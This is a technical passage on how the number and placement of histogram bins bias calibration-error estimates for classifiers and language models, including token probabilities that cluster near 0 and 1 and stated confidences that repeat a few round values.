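The Freedman-Diaconis and Scott rules produce too many bins for this model, but using the exact histogram formula behind them would not help. The density is flat, so the best histogram has a single bin, and with one bin the calibration estimate misses nearly all of the error.

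The estimate also varies randomly from test to test, with a standard deviation of about 0.0015 with three bins and 0.0017 with ten. With three bins, the average estimate is nearly right, but a single test of 1,000 answers could easily give 0.002 or 0.005. With ten bins, the bias is about as large as the standard deviation, and averaging over repeated tests would reduce the random variation but not the bias.

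The best number of bins changes with the gap, while the histogram rules still give ten. The biases cancel at about four bins if the slope doubles, so that the gap runs from $+0.2$ to $-0.2$, and at fewer than two if the slope halves. For ten bins to be right with 1,000 answers, the slope would have to be around 3 in size, so the gap would change by about 0.15 within every bin. A gap that steep would have to alternate between rising and falling to stay within its possible range.

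### Absolute calibration error

Most published values use the absolute form, L1, which binning affects differently. Within each bin, the population version of the estimate uses the absolute value of the average gap, which is smaller than the average absolute gap only if the bin contains gaps of both signs. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, uses the same triangle-inequality argument to show that binning cannot increase a related L1 measure for forecasts of continuous quantities.

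If a model is overconfident at every score, a single bin therefore gives the true L1 error, apart from sampling noise. The estimate is mean confidence minus accuracy. Such a model with a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 74% has an L1 error of 0.14, however unevenly the overconfidence is distributed. A single bin underestimates the squared error, though, when the gap between confidence and accuracy varies across scores.

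The absolute gap equals the gap multiplied by its sign. If we knew the sign at each score, we could estimate the calibration error by averaging $Y - Z$ where the gap is positive and $Z - Y$ where it is negative, without knowing the size of the gap. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *V-ECE* to build an estimator without bins. They show that its bias comes from scores where it has the wrong sign, weighted by the size of the gap. Such mistakes are most likely where the gap is close to zero, so they add little bias. They also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in a very simple setting.

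The ordinary binned estimate chooses a sign for each bin after seeing the outcomes. If the true gap is zero, the bin still contributes a positive amount, whether its accuracy happens to be high or low. For a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$, the average absolute value is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8s$. A calibrated model with $B$ equal-mass bins has $n/B$ answers in each, so

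$$\text{L1 noise bias} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2B}{\pi n}} \times \text{the mean of } \sqrt{g(1-g)}.$$

With 15 bins, 1,000 answers and a mean of 0.3, this comes to 0.029, so a perfectly calibrated model would score 2.9 percentage points on average. Using five bins would reduce this to 1.7 points, and using 10,000 answers with 15 bins would reduce it to 0.9.

The bias nearly disappears when a bin's true gap is large compared with its noise. If the true gap equals one standard deviation of the noise, the average measured gap is 17% too large. At two standard deviations, the excess is below 1%. In the case just described, each bin's noise is about 3.7 points. A model that is overconfident by 10 points at every score would therefore get nearly the right L1 error, while a perfectly calibrated model would appear to be off by 2.9 points. This narrows the measured difference between well-calibrated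 and poorly calibrated models.

In the example with scores from 0.5 to 1, the true L1 error is 0.050. If we treat the noise as normal, the average estimate is 0.011 with one bin, 0.050 with two, 0.051 with three and 0.059 with ten. The two-bin estimate is accurate because the bins meet at 0.75, where the gap changes sign, so neither bin mixes positive and negative gaps.

We can also find a cancellation width for L1 when the gap crosses zero once, in a straight line. Both biases then arise near the crossing. The bin that contains it loses $p\,|r'|\,h^2/12$, averaged over the possible positions of the bin edges. Noise in that bin and its neighbours adds $g(1-g)/(nh\,|r'|)$. The two are equal when

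$$h^3 = \frac{12\,g(1-g)}{n\,p\,r'^2},$$

with every quantity taken at the crossing. This is another derivation of our own, and the cube root appears again. For the example it gives a width of 0.19, the same as for the squared error.

### Measurements of the bias

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulation. The true calibration error is unknown on real data, so they chose a score distribution and a calibration curve and calculated the true error from those. They then drew 1,000 artificial datasets, computed the binned estimate on each, and subtracted the true error from the average estimate.

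To keep the simulations realistic, they fitted the curves to ten sets of published outputs from four types of image classifier on three datasets. They modeled the scores with beta distributions, which are flexible and cover the range from 0 to 1. They fitted several simple regression models to the calibration curves and kept the best one for each set of outputs. They measured error as the square root of the squared form, so their percentages are not L1 values.

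The estimate could be too high or too low, and the number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. Even with 5,000 answers, the ordinary binned estimate for such a model could be off by two percentage points. With 200 answers, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed.

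These figures fit the formula for noise bias, $B/(6n)$. With 15 equal-width bins, evenly spread scores and 5,000 answers, the formula gives 0.0005, whose square root is 2.2 points. With 200 answers it gives 0.0125, whose square root is 11 points. An estimate of 12% is 0.0144 when squared. Subtracting the noise bias of 0.0125 leaves 0.0019, whose square root is about 4.4 points, close to the lower of the two true errors that Roelofs and colleagues report.

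They also simulated a calibrated model with evenly spread scores and equal-mass bins, and found that four or fewer bins worked best. This makes sense because a calibrated model has no gaps between confidence and accuracy that wide bins could average out, so extra bins only add error from noise. As in our example, the scatter of the estimates depended little on the number of bins.

Bias and scatter together make small errors hard to detect. In another simulation, Roelofs and colleagues set the threshold for calling a model miscalibrated so that only 5% of calibrated models would exceed it. They needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a true error of two points. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above ten points. These limits applied both to the usual estimate and to their own alternative, which chooses the number of bins from the data.

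Noise bias can also distort comparisons between models, because it depends on accuracy. For a calibrated model that is right 95% of the time at every score, $\sqrt{g(1-g)}$ is 0.22. At 70% accuracy it is 0.46, so the same bins add about twice as much to the L1 error of the less accurate model. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found this effect among image classifiers whose scores had been recalibrated. Calibration error rose or fell almost linearly with classification error, and the number of bins determined whether more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated.

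A calibration estimate can rise with the number of bins because finer bins reveal miscalibration that wider ones hide, or because they add noise. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) tested a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 ImageNet pictures. The estimated error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and rose significantly with more. They argued that the finer bins had revealed hidden miscalibration, and concluded that the true error was at least twice as high. But if $g(1-g)$ averages 0.15, noise adds 0.0006 to an uncorrected squared error with 100 equal-mass bins and 25,000 pictures. The square root of 0.0006 is about 0.024, so noise alone could produce an estimate of about that size. Subtracting an estimate of the noise bias, as Kumar and colleagues do elsewhere in the paper, helps separate the two explanations.

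### A bound that also gives the cube root

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive a cube-root rule for the L1 error without specifying a particular gap. They make two assumptions:

- The scores have a density, so no single score value has a positive probability.
- The calibration curve is Lipschitz, which means that its slope never exceeds some limit $L$ in size.

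They then bound the average distance between the binned estimate and the true error. For $B$ equal-width bins the bound is

$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{n}}.$$

The left-hand term bounds the binning loss, and the right-hand term bounds the error from a finite sample. The bound for equal-mass bins has extra terms, but both bounds are smallest when $B$ grows in proportion to $n^{1/3}$, and the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$. Earlier work had bounded the sampling error for equal-mass bins only, and less tightly.

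This supports the cube root but doesn't provide a number of bins. For equal-width bins, setting the derivative of the bound to zero gives

$$B = \bigl[2(1+L)\bigr]^{2/3}\left(\frac{n}{2\ln 2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

In our example the calibration curve has a slope of 0.6, so with 1,000 answers the formula gives about 19 bins across the whole scale, roughly ten of them in the occupied half. The bound on the error is then 0.25, five times the true L1 error of 0.050. The actual bias is 0.009 with ten occupied bins and smaller with two or three. Minimising a loose bound on the error does not necessarily minimise the error, so the constant in front of $n^{1/3}$ has little meaning. Futami and Fujisawa set the constant to 1 in their experiments, which would give ten bins for 1,000 answers.

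The bound is loose partly because it treats the scores and the calibration curve separately. A perfectly calibrated model has $g(z) = z$ and $L = 1$, so the bound allows a binning loss of $2/B$, although the real loss is zero. When a smooth gap crosses zero only a few times, its L1 binning loss falls in proportion to $1/B^2$, as in the calculation for a single crossing. Futami and Fujisawa's conclusion that binning cannot benefit from a calibration curve smoother than they assume therefore seems too pessimistic.

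### Gaps that no rule can anticipate

All these calculations assume that the gap changes slowly enough for bins to follow it. Without that assumption, Kumar and colleagues show that for any fixed set of bins, there are outcomes for which the binned error is zero in the population while the true error, in root form, is at least 0.49. The model's predictions are too high in half of each bin and too low in the other half, so the average prediction in each bin matches the average outcome.

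In an example from Chatterjee and Barber, the scores spread evenly from $c$ to $1-c$, and the gap switches between $+c$ and $-c$, completing $m$ full cycles over that range, where $m$ is adjustable. The true squared error is always $c^2$, but with $B$ bins the population version of the estimate is at most $c^2B/m$.

With $c = 0.2$, 100 cycles and 2,000 answers, the scores run from 0.2 to 0.8, and both histogram rules give about 13 bins. The true squared error is 0.04, but the average estimate is at most about 0.007, even including the noise bias. The scores would have the same distribution with one cycle, a thousand cycles, or no gap at all, so both rules would still give about 13 bins.

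More bins help only up to a point. With 200 bins lined up exactly with the half-cycles, there is no binning loss, but noise adds about 0.018 and the estimate averages 0.058. Chatterjee and Barber tested this case with 10, $\sqrt{n}$ and $n/10$ bins. The estimates with 10 and $\sqrt{n}$ bins remained poor as the sample grew. With $n/10$ bins, the bias persisted because the number of answers per bin did not increase. They use the example to argue for an estimator that compares answers that have neighbouring scores instead of sorting answers into bins.

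The right number of bins also depends on whether the aim is to measure an error or to detect one. Kipnis considers tests of forecasts that give a distribution for a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. If the forecasts are calibrated, each outcome's quantile in its forecast distribution is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Kipnis derives a maximum number of bins for detecting a departure from uniformity of total size $\varepsilon$. This maximum is proportional to $n^2\varepsilon^4$, so it grows much faster than the cube root of $n$. In one example, the quantiles of 5,000 outcomes have a density that oscillates 50 times around the uniform density, with $\varepsilon = 0.127$. If the rates of false alarms and missed departures may add up to at most 10%, the maximum is 303 bins.

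The histogram rules do badly in that example, even though the problem is about a density. Both give about 17 bins, which would hide more than nine-tenths of the departure. Scott's formula with the true steepness, $R \approx 1{,}970$, gives a width of 0.0085, or 118 bins, which would preserve nearly three-quarters of it. The rules fail here because they calculate $R$ as if the density were normal. In a calibration estimate for right and wrong answers, even the true $R$ would not help, because it describes only the scores.

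Looking at the outcomes as well does not fully solve the problem. Chatterjee and Barber prove that every estimator of the squared calibration error, binned or not, must be badly wrong in some situation. If the model can produce every score in some interval around $c$, there is always a population for which the estimator's average is wrong by at least

$$\frac{c(1-c)}{2}.$$

At $c = 0.5$ this is 0.125, and it does not shrink as the sample grows.

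The proof compares two populations. In the first, the model is perfectly calibrated, so the true error is zero, and all its scores are close to $c$, so each answer is right with a probability of about $c$. The second is a fixed list of an enormous number of answers drawn from the first. Every score on the list belongs to a single answer that is either right or wrong, so the gap at each score is $Y - Z$ and the true squared error is about $c(1-c)$. A test that draws 1,000 answers from a list of a billion will almost never pick the same one twice, so its results look just like those from the calibrated population. Any estimator therefore has nearly the same average for both populations, and that average must differ from one of the two true errors by at least about $c(1-c)/2$.

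The second population is very artificial, since a tiny change in score can turn certain success into certain failure. Any guarantee about calibration error has to rule out such behaviour by assumption. Futami and Fujisawa do so by limiting the slope. Roelofs and colleagues argue that for models trained in the usual way, accuracy should not fall as confidence rises, though sampling noise can make it appear to. If they are right, the gap can fall no faster than the score rises. Each drop from $+0.2$ to $-0.2$ in the oscillating example would then take up at least 0.4 of the score scale. The scores there cover only 0.6, so only one such drop would fit, instead of a hundred.

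## Continuous scores that pile up near 0 and 1

Language models often give almost all of the probability to one answer, so many of their scores cluster very close to 0 or 1. The theory behind the Freedman-Diaconis and Scott rules doesn't hold for these scores, because it assumes a density without such steep peaks. The clustering does less harm to estimates of calibration error.

### Scores read from answer tokens

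A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. On a multiple-choice test, researchers prompt the model to reply with a single letter and use the probability of that letter as its confidence score.

This score has two versions. The raw version is the letter's probability among all tokens. The normalized version divides it by the total probability of the valid letters. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.30, the other letters 0.05 together, and words such as "The" 0.65, the raw score is 0.30 and the normalized score is 0.86. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, compared the two on five small models, five datasets and five prompts. Switching between them changed the ten-bin calibration error by 0.149 on average, and in one case moved it from 0.891 to 0.066. Part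 of this came from a mismatch in how their software identified the model's answer, but the average change was still 0.114 after they corrected it. By comparison, going from 5 to 20 bins changed the error by only 0.023 in the 1,065-item test described earlier.

Scores tend to move toward 1 after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, examined normalized scores from up to 20 models on four multiple-choice datasets. Many of the instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, so their scores barely varied between questions. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning consistently raised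 confidence but changed accuracy little.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which can push scores even closer to 1. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, explain that the reasoning often already contains the conclusion. When it does, the probability of the final token mostly measures whether the model will repeat what it has just written. They smooth the scores by sampling several lines of reasoning for each question and averaging the resulting probabilities. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, handled the same problem in Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 235B on two of the tests by cutting off the reasoning at 95% of its length and reading the probabilities there. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) also found that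 probabilities were more spread out when Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model answered without reasoning first.

In tests by Müller and colleagues, scores collapsed toward 1 for the reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral but stayed spread out for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which compared several options in their written reasoning. Small models can also have low scores on hard questions. Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.227 and a calibration error of 0.085 on a ten-option test run by Karmakar and Chatterjee. The difference between mean score and accuracy can't exceed the calibration error, so the model's mean score was at most about 0.31.

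A score for the chosen answer can pile up near 1 but not near 0, because the most likely of four options has a normalized probability of at least 0.25. Yes-or-no scores can pile up at both ends. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used a model to judge which of two responses was better, and most of the model's token probabilities were above 0.8 or below 0.2.

Wrong answers can get high scores. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that standard methods for converting token probabilities into confidence scores gave values above 0.8 whether or not the answer was right. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) reported that three models gave 262, 96 and 214 wrong answers with scores above 0.95.

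The distributions in these studies have the same general shape, but the studies give no common figure for the share of scores above 0.9 or 0.99, so the examples below cover a range of shares. The examples treat the scores as continuous, which is reasonable for token probabilities because *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that fewer than 1% of them were multiples of 5%.

### When the best histogram width stops existing

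The 1981 theorem requires $R$, the integral of the density's squared slope, to be finite. The beta distribution, which Roelofs and colleagues fitted to image classifiers' scores, meets this requirement only for some parameter values. Its density is proportional to $z^{\alpha-1}(1-z)^{\beta-1}$. Near the top of the scale, where $u = 1 - z$ is small, the density behaves like $u^{\beta-1}$ and its squared slope like $u^{2\beta-4}$. The integral of $u^{2\beta-4}$ down to zero is finite only if $2\beta - 4 > -1$, so $\beta$ must exceed 3/2. The exception is $\beta = 1$, where $u^{\beta-1}$ is constant and the slope at the top stays finite. The same condition applies to $\alpha$ at the bottom of the scale.

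$R$ is therefore finite only if each parameter equals 1 or is greater than 3/2. A beta density rises without limit at 0 or 1 when the parameter for that end is below 1, so $R$ is infinite for any beta density that piles up this way.

We can find out what replaces the usual formula by taking the simplest such density,

$$f(u) = a\,u^{a-1}, \qquad 0 < a < 1,$$

which is close to an example that Freedman and Diaconis give. The share of scores within a distance $u$ of 1 is $u^a$. With $a = 0.2$, for example, 63% of the scores are above 0.9 and 40% are above 0.99.

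A top bin of width $h$ holds a share $h^a$ of the scores, so the histogram's average height there is $h^{a-1}$. For $a > 1/2$ its squared bias is

$$\int_0^h \bigl(a\,u^{a-1} - h^{a-1}\bigr)^2\,du = \frac{(1-a)^2}{2a-1}\,h^{2a-1}.$$

The other bins add smaller amounts that shrink at the same rate. The total squared bias is therefore proportional to $h^{2a-1}$ instead of $h^2$, while the variance term is still about $1/(nh)$. Minimizing their sum gives an optimal bin width proportional to $n^{-1/(2a)}$, which shrinks faster than the usual $n^{-1/3}$.

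With $a = 0.75$ and 1,000 scores, the best histogram has about 16 bins. The Freedman-Diaconis rule gives about 10, which increases the error by only about 6%. With a million scores, the best histogram has about 1,590 bins, but the rule gives 95, and the resulting error is 2.7 times the minimum.

When $a$ is at most 1/2, the integral of $f(u)^2$ is infinite, and so is the squared bias in the top bin. Every bin width then has infinite error, so no width is best. Measuring error by the area between the two density curves avoids this problem, because that area is never more than 2. Devroye and Lugosi (2004) use this measure to choose bin widths for a class of densities that includes every density on the scale from 0 to 1.

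Some sharply peaked densities do satisfy the theorem. A score's log-odds are

$$x = \ln\frac{z}{1-z},$$

which is 0 for a score of 0.5, 2.2 for 0.9, 4.6 for 0.99 and 6.9 for 0.999. If the log-odds follow a normal distribution, the scores have a logit-normal density. This density falls to zero at both ends faster than any power of the distance, so $R$ is finite. It can still be enormous. When most scores are close to 1 and the log-odds have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

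$$R \approx \frac{e^{\,3\mu + 9\sigma^2/4}}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}\left(\frac14 + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\mu = 3$ and $\sigma = 2$, about 66% of the scores are above 0.9 and 21% are above 0.99. $R$ is about 3.5 million, compared with 4 for the density $2z$ used earlier. For 1,000 scores, direct calculation shows that the error is smallest with about 170 bins. The theorem's formula gives a width of 0.0012, or about 830 bins, because it is meant for large samples, and 1,000 scores are too few for a density that peaks within 0.001 of the end of the scale. The Freedman-Diaconis rule gives 34 bins, and the resulting error is more than four times the minimum.

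### The two rules on 1,000 piled-up scores

The table applies both rules to 1,000 scores with the density $a\,u^{a-1}$.

| $a$ | Scores above 0.9 | Scores above 0.99 | Scott bins | Share in top bin | Freedman-Diaconis bins | Share in top bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 10 | 32% | 10 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 40% | 11 | 61% | 21 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 63% | 14 | 77% | 89 | 64% |
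| 0.04 | 91% | 83% | 21 | 88% | 6,600 | 70% |

At $a = 0.2$, both rules leave more than half of the scores in one bin. At $a = 0.04$, the Freedman-Diaconis rule gives more than six times as many bins as there are scores, yet the top bin still holds 70% of the scores. Most of the other 300 or so scores share a bin with few or no others.

The large bin count comes from the interquartile range. If more than 75% of the scores are within 0.001 of 1, both quartiles are too, so the interquartile range is below 0.001. With 1,000 scores, the bin width is then below 0.0002, and covering the whole scale takes more than 5,000 bins. Scott's rule is steadier because the few low scores keep the standard deviation large. The interquartile range ignores a few distant points, which is useful in a histogram of ordinary data, but here those points determine how much of the scale the bins have to cover.

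When scores pile up near 0 and 1, a small change in the mix of questions could make the Freedman-Diaconis rule jump from a few bins to thousands. Suppose all 1,000 scores are within 0.001 of either 0 or 1. If 70% are at the top and 30% at the bottom, the quartiles are at opposite ends, the interquartile range is about 1 and the rule gives five bins. If the split is 80% and 20%, both quartiles are at the top and the rule gives more than 5,000 bins.

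### Effect on the calibration estimate

When scores pile up near 0 and 1, the absolute (L1) calibration error depends less on the number of bins. For any choice of bins, the estimate is at least the absolute difference between mean score and accuracy, and at most the average of $|Y - Z|$ over individual answers. If the mean score is 0.99 and the accuracy is 80%, the lower limit is 0.19. Wrong answers add at most 0.20 to the upper limit and right answers at most 0.01, so the estimate is between 0.19 and 0.21 however the scores are binned.

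In such a case the estimate is little more than the model's error rate. Müller and colleagues warn that it can be misleadingly low when the narrow range of scores happens to match the model's accuracy, even though the scores don't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The squared (L2) error remains sensitive to the choice of bins. In the same example it is 0.036 with one bin and nearly 0.2 with one bin per answer.

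When scores are less extreme, the result depends on the shape of the gap. The density of the scores only acts as a weight in the binning loss, so a spike in the density is harmless if the gap changes slowly there. For 1,000 scores with $a = 0.2$ and the gap $r(z) = -0.4(z - 0.75)$ from the earlier example, the true squared error is 0.0112. Four equal-width bins give an average estimate of 0.0113, although 76% of the scores are in the top bin. The 21 bins from the Freedman-Diaconis rule give 0.0156, because the extra bins add noise and almost no information about the gap.

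A gap that changes quickly near 1 is harder to measure. Such a gap arises when a model's log-odds are all too large by the same factor $T$. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, corrects this error by dividing the log-odds by $T$. With $T = 2$, a score of 0.9 corresponds to an accuracy of 75%, 0.99 to 91%, 0.999 to 97% and 0.9999 to 99%, so the overconfidence falls from 15 points to 1 within the top tenth of the scale. Near 1 the gap is roughly $-\sqrt{u}$, whose slope grows without limit. With $a = 0.2$ as well, the average squared slope $E[r'(Z)^2]$ is infinite, so the earlier formula for the binning loss no longer works.

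The loss itself is still finite, and we can calculate it directly. The true squared error for this second gap is 0.0087.

| Equal-width bins | Average estimate, straight-line gap (true value 0.0112) | Average estimate, temperature gap (true value 0.0087) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0113 | 0.0069 |
| 10 | 0.0132 | 0.0090 |
| 21 | 0.0156 | 0.0122 |

The best number of bins rises from about four for the first gap to about ten for the second. Scott's rule gives 11 for both, which happens to be close to the best number for the second. With 21 bins, the estimate leaves out nearly half of the squared error among the scores in the top bin. The total estimate is still too high, because noise from all the bins adds more than this omission removes.

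The absolute error loses less in the top bin. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a model can be underconfident by at most $1 - z$ at a score $z$, which leaves little underconfidence near the top of the scale to cancel out overconfidence. In the top bin of the 21, cancellation can hide at most 0.0085 of the absolute error. A wide top bin can still mislead anyone who wants to know how reliable a score of 0.999 is, because it averages accuracy over all the scores above 0.95.

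### Equal-mass bins

Equal-mass bins are narrow where scores are crowded. With ten bins and $a = 0.2$, the top bin starts at 0.99999 and the next two at 0.9997 and 0.998. The lowest bin covers 0 to 0.41.

Nixon and colleagues recommended equal-mass bins because, when scores are high, one or two equal-width bins typically determine most of the calibration error. In their tests with 10 to 50 bins, the rankings of recalibration methods were also more consistent when the bins had equal mass. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It used 15 equal-mass bins to avoid crowding most answers into a few bins. Recalibration reduced the error on held-out questions from 0.183 to 0.090.

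For the squared error, equal-mass bins have a noise bias of about $E[g(Z)(1-g(Z))]\,B/n$, which averages over answers instead of over the scale. The bias is smaller when many answers are almost certain to be right. For the temperature gap, 21 equal-mass bins give an average estimate of 0.0113, compared with 0.0122 for equal-width bins. The improvement is modest because 21 bins are still too many, and equal-mass binning does not determine the number of bins.

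### Locally varying widths

A histogram can also use a different width at each point. Repeating Scott's calculation at a single score gives a best width of

$$h(z)^3 = \frac{6\,f(z)}{n\,f'(z)^2}.$$

With $a = 0.2$ and 1,000 scores, the width is 0.042 at a score of 0.9, 0.005 at 0.99 and 0.0006 at 0.999. It shrinks almost in proportion to the score's distance from 1.

*An optimal variable cell histogram based on sample spacings* (Kanazawa, 1993) describes a practical way to place such bins. The method chooses the edges from the observed values, using the distances between neighboring values to estimate the density. It measures error by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two densities and so gives less weight to high peaks. The proof that the edges converge to the best ones requires a density that stays away from both zero and infinity, which excludes the power-law densities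 used here.

These widths are best for a histogram, but calibration needs different ones. The binning loss and the noise bias at a score $z$ cancel when

$$h(z)^3 = \frac{12\,g(z)\bigl(1-g(z)\bigr)}{n\,f(z)\,r'(z)^2}.$$

For the straight-line gap, this gives a width of about 0.1 at a score of 0.99, roughly twenty times the histogram width. A histogram needs narrow bins to show the density spike, but the gap changes so little there that one wide bin is enough to measure it. To use the calibration formula on real data, we would have to estimate the slope of the gap, which is hard when outcomes are only 0 or 1.

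### The log-odds scale

A third option is to convert scores to log-odds and then use equal-width bins. This makes the data in the logit-normal example exactly normal, the case the histogram rules were designed for. For the density $a\,u^{a-1}$, it turns the spike at 1 into a long, smooth tail.

Converting the scores to log-odds also changes which answers share a bin, because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Multiplying every score by 100 would not change the bins' contents, since the bin width would grow by the same factor. With $a = 0.2$, the Freedman-Diaconis rule puts all 1,000 answers into about 21 bins on the original scale, and the top bin holds every score above 0.953. On the log-odds scale, the rule gives a width of 1.15, which divides those same scores among as many as 28 bins. The true calibration error is the same on both scales, because it depends only on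 each answer's score and chance of being right, but the estimate from a width rule depends partly on this arbitrary choice of scale. Equal-mass bins avoid this problem because converting to log-odds preserves the order of the scores.

Binning by log-odds works well for the temperature gap, which changes gradually on that scale. The Freedman-Diaconis rule then gives an average estimate of about 0.010, closer to the true 0.0087 than the 0.0122 it gives on the original scale. It uses more bins, about 35, but accuracy in the highest ones is so close to 1 that they add almost no noise. If accuracy levels off at 90% for the highest scores, as in the straight-line example, each of those bins adds noise without capturing any change in the gap. The estimate is then nearly as inflated as it was with 21 bins on the original scale.

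Log-odds are also infinite at scores of exactly 0 or 1, which rounding can produce. Single precision, a common number format, rounds any value within about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of 1 to exactly 1. With $a = 0.2$, this gives about 3% of the scores the same value.

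## Stated confidences that repeat a few round numbers

Rounding makes a few token probabilities exactly equal. But when a model writes its confidence as a number, such as "95", nearly all of its answers receive one of a handful of values. Each of these values is an atom, a single score that a positive share of answers receives.

Researchers often have to use stated confidences because many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models through commercial services, none of which returned usable probabilities.

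### How few values models use

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) measured this repetition in six models. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU, the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set, and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They prompted each model to give an answer and then state its confidence as a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (certainty).

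Three values covered between 78.2% and 92.1% of each model's answers. Of the 101 values on offer, the models used only 15 to 28.

| Model | Most common value | Share of answers | Accuracy at that value | Share of top three values | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
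| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

All six models were overconfident by 10 to 29 percentage points at the confidence value they stated most often. When Gemini stated a confidence of 100, its answers were right 79% of the time, barely above its overall accuracy of 78%.

Changing the prompt makes models give round numbers less often, but they still favor them. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 3 to 38, at least 58% of each model's replies were multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 possible numbers are. Random sampling made little difference. At a temperature of 1, GPT-5.2 still stated a confidence that was a multiple of five for 88% of its MMLU answers.

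Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three smaller reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, also put most of their stated confidences on a few high values, with fewer than 5% below 0.5. They then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with a reward for good calibration. Its calibration error fell, but it still used few distinct values. They argue that the training update for each value is proportional to how often the model already produces it, so training hardly changes how often rare values appear. Fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning, on examples balanced across the whole scale, did spread the values out, so future models may cluster less on a few values.

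Agreement, another common score, also produces atoms. A researcher asks the model the same question $m$ times, and the score is $k/m$, where $k$ is the number of replies that match the chosen answer. Ten samples therefore allow only the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Many questions probably score 1, because a model often gives the same answer every time. Wang and colleagues found a similar concentration of values when they estimated success rates from 50 attempts per question. Their training targets combined these rates with whether each reply was right, and 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model often solved a question every time or never.

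### Why atoms defeat the histogram rules

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and states a confidence of 100 for 200 of them, 95 for 580, 90 for 120, 85 for 40, 80 for 30, 70 for 20 and 50 for 10. Dividing these confidences by 100 gives scores from 0.5 to 1.

These scores have no density for a histogram to estimate. The share of scores at or below a given point jumps from 22% to 80% at 0.95, because 58% of the scores are exactly 0.95. No density can produce such a jump, since the area under a density curve over a single point is zero. A narrow bin of width $h$ around 0.95 has a height of $0.58/h$, which doubles every time the width halves. The integrated error that Scott minimized and the steepness $R$ in the formula for the best width are therefore undefined.

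The rules still return a number, because they need only a measure of spread. In order of size, the 250th and 750th scores are both 0.95, so the interquartile range is zero and the Freedman-Diaconis width is zero too. Now move 40 answers from 95 to 90. The 250th score becomes 0.90, the interquartile range becomes 0.05, and the width is

$$h = \frac{2 \times 0.05}{\sqrt[3]{1000}} = 0.01,$$

or 100 bins across the whole scale. A change in 4% of the answers has taken the rule from no usable width to a hundred bins.

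The interquartile range is exactly zero only if one value holds at least about half of the answers, or about three quarters if that value is 100, the top of the scale. On Dai and Wang's figures, five of the six models fall short of this. Qwen3-235B could reach it, but only if the answers above and below 95 split almost evenly. More often, the interquartile range is the distance between the two repeated values that the quartiles fall on, such as 0.05 or 0.10. With 1,000 answers, the Freedman-Diaconis rule then gives 100 or 50 bins, respectively.

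Scott's rule is steadier. In the example, the standard deviation of 0.070 gives a width of 0.025, or 41 bins across the whole scale, both before and after the 40 answers move. However, the lowest tenth of the answers accounts for 78% of the variance, so the width depends mostly on a few unusual answers and very little on the spacing of the atoms.

A more data-driven rule does no better. One of the settings in NumPy, named after the statistician Stone, tries different numbers of bins and keeps the one with the lowest estimated histogram error. For $B$ bins over data with range $w$, this estimate is

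$$\frac{B}{w}\left(2 - (n+1)\sum_b p_b^2\right),$$

where $p_b$ is the share of answers in bin $b$. With spread-out scores, the sum shrinks as the number of bins grows. With atoms, it can't fall below the sum of the squared shares of the atoms, which is 0.39 in the example. The bracket is therefore about $-392$ or lower for every $B$, and the estimate keeps improving as bins are added. The rule picks 100 bins, the most it's allowed to try for a sample of this size.

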